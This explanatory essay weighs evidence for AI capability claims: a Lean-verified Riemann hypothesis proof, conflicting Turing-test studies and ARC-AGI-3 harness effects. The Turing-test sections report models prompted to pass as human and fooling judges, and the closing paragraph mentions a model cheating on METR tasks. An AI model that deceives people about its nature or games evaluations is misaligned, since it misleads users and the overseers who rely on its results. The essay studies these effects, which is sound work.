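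Lean requires the author to spell out every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and shows that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the author wrote 2(a × b) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the steps, or on how many earlier versions failed.

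A week before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four in the proof's favour.

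The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Alpöge did not write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project it was part of. The statement is that, for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement.

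Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The checker could still have had a bug, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The proof passed several of these versions. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, they can't accept a false result.

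*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another set of checks, run at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel checked 1,484,729 separate declarations and found no errors. Rubinstein ran the checks with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The risk of circularity is limited because the kernels determined whether the proof passed, Rubinstein published his scripts, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT reached the same result separately.

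In their statement, the communities certified only the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's checks covered five theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a wider family of functions. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. The shorter proof passed checks in six kernels.

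Other teams have repeated the check of the proof using the original materials and got the same answer, in some cases byte for byte. Few results in AI research are this reproducible, but nobody outside Anthropic has reproduced the discovery of the proof.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that in December the institute had not decided how to treat a proof that relied so heavily on AI. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

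Mathematicians also don't yet understand the argument. Rubinstein's draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't fully prove. But human experts have already worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

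### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement captures the problem people cared about. This was easy to settle for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short and experts had vetted it beforehand. It has been harder for the Navier–Stokes problem, another Clay Institute prize problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down.

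In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a "forced" version of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. An internal model found the proof and Astra formalized it in Lean. Community members ran the Lean proof through checkers they had built, and it passed. Yet Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still dispute whether it answers the original question. The Clay Institute's official description accepts certain breakdowns under a smooth outside force. But a proof of the forced version doesn't show what happens to a fluid without that force, so even a logically perfect proof can disappoint someone who wanted to know that.

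Lean also doesn't record who contributed what. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he found a chain of mathematical transformations to replace a technique that doesn't work with whole numbers, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He also says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

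These accounts suggest that both contributed a great deal, but they can't replace the transcripts. The division of labour matters under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". A model that needs a specialist to choose the approach is less autonomous than one that finds the approach itself. Author lists don't settle how the work was divided. OpenAI has named no human authors on its recent mathematical results, but a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one of the papers was the work of "everyone at OpenAI".

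The number of failed attempts could also change how reliable a system appears. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a company that makes 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^3000). A proof checker makes this strategy practical because it can pick out a valid proof without anyone reading the failed ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. That number would be remarkable in any case, but 706 successes in 1,000 attempts would indicate a much more reliable system than 706 in 100,000.

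Outsiders can't measure the success rate because Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement did not identify the version. The Sparks paper has the same problem: outsiders can't measure the success rate there either.

De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because people can understand them, share them and check them without having to trust anyone. In their view, a proof that only machines can follow gives a reason to believe the theorem but no insight into why it is true. This seems to be a good argument about what mathematicians should want, but a weak reason to doubt the theorem. Mathematicians expected the Riemann hypothesis to require a new kind of mathematics, or a new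 connection between distant fields. Until someone understands the proof, it will also be hard to tell whether Claude found a deep idea, developed one of Alpöge's, or did an enormous amount of fairly ordinary work.

A checker also can't show how far the ability extends. Elon Musk said the proof meant superintelligence had arrived. NDTV (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still can't drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. Mathematics is unusual because a model can try a step, learn at once whether it is valid and try again, which it can't do in physics. Inc. Russia reported that in November a physicist working with GPT-6 Astra published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity. Software might check its algebra, but only observations could show whether the theory describes the real world.

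### Credit for unpublished work

Credit for a discovery is harder to assign when a model may have drawn on other people's unpublished work. Suppose a company announces that its model has discovered a new enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. A university group replies that it had been studying the enzyme for years and discussed its findings with the same model.

A laboratory could test whether the enzyme works as the company says, but that wouldn't settle who discovered it. If the model had access to the group's findings, what it added might be a crucial step or only a restatement. To find out, someone would need to compare the group's dated records and its conversations with the model against the transcripts of the company's own work.

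The Riemann proof is much less open to this doubt. Nobody had published a proof that Claude could have retrieved, and hundreds of specialists would have noticed one. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had shared an unfinished proof with colleagues before Alpöge's announcement. But his former thesis adviser says that his proof takes a completely different approach, and reviewers have since found possible problems in it. Claude's finished proof was new, though Claude drew on published mathematics, as human mathematicians do, and it is fair to ask who deserves credit for that earlier work.

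### What one verified result can show

The best argument for taking such cases seriously is that a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. "No language model can contribute a decisive step to a major open problem" is a claim about every model and every attempt, so it is false even if Claude failed 2,999 times and succeeded once. The success doesn't have to be typical, and nobody has to repeat it. Researchers call such a success an existence proof, meaning evidence that a system did something at least once.

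The Riemann case is a strong existence proof because the result is hard to explain away. Seventeen million lines of valid reasoning can't be a lucky guess. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a landmark for AI years earlier, so nobody picked it afterwards because a model happened to solve it. The proof also came sooner than informed people expected. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave only a 10% chance that any further Clay prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Anyone who argued that language models can only repeat what they have read now has to explain this proof or give up the argument.

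Alpöge and Claude found the proof together, so it shows that such a partnership could find it, but not that Claude could have done so alone. OpenAI's results may be better evidence of what models can do alone, but that depends on how much its staff contributed.

An AGI claim also needs more evidence than examples of a system succeeding can supply. Successes in enough fields would show breadth, but whether a system meets the charter's definition depends on how well it usually performs. In the bug-fixing study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the number of tasks one model solved at least once was more than three times the number it solved every time, so a list of its successes would have made it look far more reliable than it was. ARC Prize's definition depends on how much practice a system needs to learn something new, which a finished proof doesn't show.

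## Conversation tests with human judges

No program can check whether a conversation shows intelligence, although a computer can check a proof. The oldest proposal is to have many people each question a machine, while researchers count how often it passes for a person. Two teams recently did this with language models and reached opposite conclusions.

### Turing's game and the versions now in use

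*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes an imitation game with three players who communicate in typed text. An interrogator questions a man and a woman and then says which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for a woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by answering truthfully. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. His criterion therefore compares the machine's results with the man's. If interrogators decide wrongly in 30 of 100 games against a man, a machine has to mislead them in about 30 of 100.

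Turing was not consistent about the details, and a few pages later the machine plays against a man, with no woman in the game. Most researchers now use a version in which a machine and a person both claim to be the human. Turing's paper also predicts that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes of questioning. This is a separate forecast, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, but people often treat it as the pass mark.

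In an even simpler version with only two players, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human, so the answer depends partly on how trusting the judge is. In one such experiment, according to *Who are you?*, judges accepted real people as human only 66% of the time. The three-player version avoids this problem because the judge knows that exactly one partner is human, and a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

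### GPT-4.5 picked as the human in 73% of games

Jones and Bergen used the three-player version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and published the peer-reviewed account as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged four rounds and was the human witness in four others. Judges chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The median game had eight messages.

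The table shows how often judges picked the machine over the person, in 1,023 games.

| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

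The persona prompt told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The other prompt only told the model to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, and gave background such as the rules of the game and recent news. The test included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, to check that the judges were paying attention, since a judge who can't tell ELIZA from a person is probably guessing.

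Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. They then tested the best performers on new judges, so the selection shouldn't have inflated the 73%. But that result is for one of the best combinations of prompt and model they could find, and GPT-4.5 did half as well without the persona.

A later repeat of the test used 205 new Prolific participants, and every game lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

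### GPT-4 Turbo identified by all but one participant

In a study posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, Temtsin and colleagues argued that nobody who claimed a machine had passed the Turing test had followed Turing's instructions faithfully. They tested GPT-4 Turbo with no time limit. They also had people play the game in which a man imitates a woman, which provides the benchmark for Turing's criterion. All but one participant correctly identified the model, and the team concluded that it could not pass a rigorous Turing test.

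Jones and Bergen report a detection rate above 90% in this study. With only one error, that implies at least 11 verdicts. If all 11 had been random guesses, the chance of at most one error would be (1 + 11)/2^11, or about 0.6%, and it would be even lower with more verdicts. So the result is very unlikely to be luck, even if the study was small.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

The longer time limit could explain the lower rate, because it gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The best evidence comes from LLaMa, which Jones and Bergen tested at both lengths with the same persona and with judges from the same website. Its rate fell from 65% to 56%, but the drop could easily be due to chance, and even after 15 minutes judges did no better than guessing. Comparing GPT-4.5's 76% with GPT-5's 59% doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit, because the model changed too.

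A model has also passed a test with no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They had predicted that it would fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. These games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, whereas the median conversation in the 15-minute games had 22 messages. The length of a game is therefore a poor measure of how hard the judge pressed. The Finnish sample is also small. Without the undecided judges, the result is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 68%, so the model may have been noticeably easier to spot than a pass suggests.

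Results also depend on who the judges are. LLaMa scored 20 points lower with undergraduates than with Prolific participants, perhaps because students could ask each other about campus life. But that gap is much too small to reduce a 73% success rate to near-total failure.

The scoring rule doesn't explain the conflict either. Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if judges were not significantly better than chance at picking the human, while Temtsin and colleagues used a game in which a man imitates a woman as the comparison. GPT-4.5 with its persona would pass under either rule, unless men fooled judges more often than it did. GPT-4 Turbo would fail the chance rule, and would pass the comparison only if judges caught the men almost as often. The rule matters more for results in between. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games, which would fail a 50% standard but pass if men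 fooled the judges 30% of the time.

That leaves the model and the prompt, which probably explain most of the difference. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo, yet without a persona, judges in the five-minute test identified it as a machine 79% of the time, fairly close to the result that Temtsin and colleagues got. Jones and Bergen did not give GPT-4o the persona in this study, so it is harder to separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt. They report that GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time in an earlier two-player test. This suggests that the prompt matters a great deal, though the two-player game is probably easier for a machine.

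The two studies may both be correct, since they tested different models under different conditions. GPT-4 Turbo failed in one, and other models given a carefully chosen prompt passed in the other. The results contradict each other only if someone treats them as claims about language models in general. They don't show whether GPT-4.5 would have failed where GPT-4 Turbo did, or whether it would still have passed if the questioning had been unlimited instead of lasting five minutes.

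A joint replication would have to vary these conditions separately. The teams could agree on two models, two prompts and two game lengths, and assign judges at random to the eight combinations. Everything else would stay the same: where the judges come from, what they and the human witnesses are told, the chat software, the delay before each reply, and a scoring rule published in advance. The same pool of judges would also play the man-imitates-woman game. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 390 games on each side of a comparison. Since every game would count towards all three comparisons, about 780 games in total would be enough, but testing whether, for example, the persona helps less in long games would take more.

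LLaMa would be the natural choice for one of the models in a repeat of the test because it is open-weight. Nobody outside OpenAI can retest GPT-4.5. Even GPT-5 would be awkward to retest, since Jones and Bergen accessed it as "gpt-5-chat-latest", which doesn't specify a fixed version.

### Pooling verdicts from conversations that never recur

No two of these conversations were the same, and nobody could repeat one exactly. The researchers therefore treat each game as one draw from all the games that could have happened under the same rules. Turing had the same idea. He suggested that several interrogators could play and someone could compile statistics on how often they were right.

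Sampling error works the same way here as in an opinion poll. If judges pick the machine as the human in a proportion p of n independent games, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona in 185 of 254 games, so p is 0.73 and the standard error is about 0.028. The true rate under those conditions is probably within 5 or 6 percentage points of 73%.

This works only if the verdicts are independent. We learn less from ten verdicts by one gullible judge than from one verdict each by ten people. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent verdicts by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of verdicts per judge and r is the correlation between one judge's verdicts. The Finnish judges gave 178 verdicts on single questions, about five each. If r were 0.3, these would be equivalent to only about 82 independent verdicts. Segersven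 and Henttonen averaged each judge's verdicts before testing them, which avoids counting the same person five times. In the English-language test, each judge talked to GPT-4.5 with its persona only once.

The same caution applies to much bigger experiments. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected 72,191 tests of 37 AI agents on six tasks, from 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The number of human judges may matter more than the number of tests for a claim about what people can detect.

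Pooled results can also hide differences between judges. LLaMa's overall 56% describes neither the students nor the Prolific participants. And 73% could mean that every judge had a 73% chance of picking GPT-4.5, or that 27% of judges could always spot it and the rest never could. With one verdict per judge, nobody can tell which is true. The difference matters because a model that some people can reliably detect is not indistinguishable from a person, regardless of the average. Jones and Bergen found no trait, such as knowledge of language models, that consistently predicted accuracy, but they did not recruit experts and suggest that future studies do.

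The average also depends on how the test is set up. Turing excluded voices so that they wouldn't reveal which player was which. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time overall. AI models can't yet replace them, because the best of the nine models tested as judges was right only 63% of the time.

### What being taken for a human shows

These experiments measure how often a particular kind of judge mistakes a system for a human under particular conditions. The results can reasonably be treated as some evidence of general intelligence, because the judge can ask about anything and follow up on a weak answer, and the model can't have memorized questions made up on the spot. Turing thought such questioning could cover almost any field of human endeavour. In the three-player version, the model also has to beat a real person who is trying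 to be judged human. A system that couldn't follow a conversation or make sense of an unexpected question would probably lose.

Turing also saw that only success on the test counts as evidence about a machine's intelligence. He noted that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would immediately give away a man who pretended to be a machine, so a machine might think very differently from a person and fail. This did not trouble him, because he cared about what it would mean if a machine succeeded. On his view, GPT-4 Turbo's failure is not evidence that it lacks intelligence.

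But the judges mostly didn't test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although GPT-4o can write computer programs and ELIZA can only follow a script. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. A test that can't distinguish between these two systems is a poor measure of general ability.

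A very capable model has to hide some of its abilities to pass. One of the best clues that a witness was human was that they did not know something any AI should know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the winning models succeeded by making humanlike mistakes and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Turing may have expected this, since in one of his sample exchanges the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

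Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than the real person in at least half of the games. This doesn't seem to follow. If judges think slang is a sign of humanity, a model can beat a real person just by using more of it. The Finnish judges made this mistake, and were wrong more often than right when they relied on style, such as colloquial language. GPT-4.5's score of 73% also means that judges were responding to some difference between the model and the person, because someone who always chose the opposite of the judge's answer would have identified the human 73% of the time.

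The need for a persona is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. Bergen says they can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires, which would be a weakness in an autonomous system. But in the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of the experiment and had it write its own instructions. They added only a rule about the length of its answers, and the model passed. That looks like progress in working out how to appear human, which GPT-4.5 could not do.

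*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) cites a more basic objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that a system with no intelligence could pass. Passing is also weak evidence that a model meets the charter's definition of AGI or ARC Prize's, because five minutes of small talk is a tiny part of most jobs and few judges tried to teach the models a new skill. The tests are better evidence for the narrower claim that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short text chat, which is useful to know when assessing the risk of fraud.

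## Benchmark experiments and the settings that change their results

Few judges in the conversation tests tried to teach a model anything new. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives a person or a model an unfamiliar game and counts how many moves each needs to work it out. Every system plays the same games, and a fixed formula, rather than a judge, scores the results. Even so, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one of ARC Prize's tests and 99.9% in another that used the same games.

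### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize foundation set up its own studio to design the games in its benchmark, as its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

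ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one example, a game code-named cd82. One key rotates a container, and another dips it in paint or pours the paint out. A player has to discover both effects, then work out that the goal is to copy a pattern in the top left corner of the screen. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Apart from the easy first level, random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

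The benchmark has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The semi-private games are called that because they have to pass through the model companies' servers during a test. Most outside researchers can use only the public set, as *Schema* (2026) did when it tested a new method of playing the games.

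### The people who set the baseline

Nearly 500 members of the public played candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game and had about 20 minutes to finish it. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

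The human baseline for a level is the number of moves made by the upper-median player among those who completed it, for example the third best of five. This excludes people who got stuck, so a system that matches the baseline on every level does considerably better than the average person who took the test.

The testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using few moves. ARC Prize doesn't tell the models how it scores them, so neither the testers nor the models had a special reason to limit their moves.

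### How the score counts moves

*VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software, gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

In this formula, h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the system made. Suppose the baseline is 20 moves. A system that takes 20 moves scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. A system that takes 10 would score 400%, but the cap limits it to 115%. An unfinished level scores zero.

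ARC Prize chose to square the ratio, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline keeps a quarter of the credit instead of half. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this as a penalty on exploration, since every move a system makes to see what happens counts against it. But people also had to explore, and the baseline includes their exploratory moves.

Later levels have more weight. In a game with six levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last and add up to 21. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or about 48%. Playing those four levels faster wouldn't raise its score, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

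The formula counts only moves, so a model can do any amount of computation before each one without affecting its score. ARC Prize defends this by arguing that moves measure how much experience of the game a player needs, which fits its definition of AGI in terms of efficient learning.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops a system that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because by then the level could earn at most 4%. But a system stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, which carry most of the weight and which it might have played well once it understood the game.

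### Two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 1%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of their play to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did but failed to work out what that meant for the whole game. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus completed the first level with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then kept that idea on the second level and never recovered.

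ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models. In July, OpenAI examined similar failures by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributed much of the confusion to the harness. Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test. OpenAI noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

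OpenAI then ran Sol with two different settings. Retained reasoning kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compaction summarized a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it generated fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

This is good evidence that the settings mattered, because the model and the games were the same in both tests. It doesn't show how much each setting contributed, since the 38.3% is for both together. OpenAI's harness also allowed 175,000 tokens of history instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says this made little difference because nearly all the text was grids, in which each character is one token.

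OpenAI ran the test, had an interest in a high score, and used games that anyone could study beforehand. These are reasons to doubt that Sol would score 38.3% on unseen games. They are weaker reasons to doubt the improvement between harnesses, because Sol had the same chance to benefit from earlier exposure to the games in both.

The experiment also doesn't prove that ARC Prize misjudged the earlier models. OpenAI's results were for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the possibility that the Claude models already had features the OpenAI models lacked in the official test. If so, lost reasoning may not explain Opus 4.7's mistakes.

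### Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for managing a long history, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies.

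| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

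At every level of reasoning effort, Astra scored higher and cost less to run with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" but only 17.5% at "low", even though each increase from "low" upwards raised its score. With its private reasoning switched off, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At "low", it may have done that thinking privately and lost it after each move. Comparing the notes that Astra wrote at the two settings could test this explanation.

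Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average of several. A gap of nearly 18 points over 55 games is probably too large to be chance alone, but one run at each setting can't show how much the scores would vary. The differences between the Provider Adapter scores are much smaller, too small to show that Astra plays better at "high" than at "max".

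The 99.9% is also the best of six results. OpenAI says the scores in its launch announcement are the highest at any effort level. Picking the highest score tends to overstate a system's usual performance. If the scores from six equally good runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will on average be nearly 4 points above the system's typical score. The effect can't be large for Astra in the Provider Adapter, because its worst score was 96.7%. TNW notes that an early draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, which is the score at "max" effort. OpenAI may just have switched to a different row of the same table.

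These runs would be hard for another group to reproduce. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and recordings of models' games, but few people have access to the semi-private games. The runs are also expensive. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while human testers were paid a little under $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

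Still, with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. It learned these games from less experience than the typical successful tester needed. Before the benchmark launched, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in the games they solved, which turned out to be wrong, at least for Astra.

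### Equal conditions or normal conditions

ARC Prize wants to test how a general system handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, and it worries that harnesses can contain the intelligence of the people who wrote them. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A more serious attempt, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses mostly measure how well their designers prepared for particular games. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness by writing down whatever it needs to remember.

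OpenAI replies that discarding a model's reasoning creates a system nobody uses. It trains its models to continue from their earlier reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT and Codex. The two settings are general features of its API and contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of this in his response, which The Decoder reports. He said that general settings available to every user are fair, but software made for the benchmark is off limits. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought the differences acceptable if everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost.

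OpenAI seems right about the comparison with people. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions in which they played. It is also the better test of a claim about Astra as a whole product, which is the kind Brockman seems to have made. ARC Prize has the better argument when the question is which company's model is stronger, though even an identical interface isn't necessarily neutral. The Standard harness favors models that put useful notes in their visible replies over those that do most of their work in private reasoning.

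Reports also disagree about who can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't access it, while TNW says any developer can use the features it relies on. Both could be true, since anyone who builds software on Astra can turn these features on, but Anthropic can't use OpenAI's system to manage Claude's memory.

Researchers also disagree about what a low score measures. A person sees a coloured picture, but the model receives the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well systems score. If perception is a large part of the difficulty, a model could plan well and still score badly. ARC Prize disagrees because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness while receiving the games in the same format. That result shows only that the format didn't prevent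 success in one game. The dispute doesn't cast doubt on high scores, since a system has to understand the grid somehow to win.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% come from different tests

OpenAI's launch announcement lists Astra's score of 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in a harness with two changed settings, while Sol ran in the Standard harness. Many news reports repeated the comparison without this detail, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too.

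Both the model and the harness changed between those scores. In the Standard harness, going from Sol to Astra raised the score by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added the other 37.2 points. But the harness might help a weaker model by a different amount. On the public games, the two settings raised Sol's score by 25 points. Separating the effects properly would require Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games. The fair comparison in OpenAI's announcement would have been 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

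OpenAI's July result caused similar confusion. The Decoder described Sol's 38.3% as beating the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol had used a different harness and played the public games, whereas ARC Prize's official scores are for the semi-private ones.

It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private set is easier. *ARC-AGI-3* says the public games are easier, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. These scores fit the paper better than the policy, unless Sol learned something from the public games during training.

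A small difference in the task list can affect a comparison between models. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Depending on how Fable did on those nine, its score over all 122 tasks could vary by up to 7.4 points, which is more than Astra's lead. The two models also ran at different effort settings.

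### Scoring rules for cheating

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

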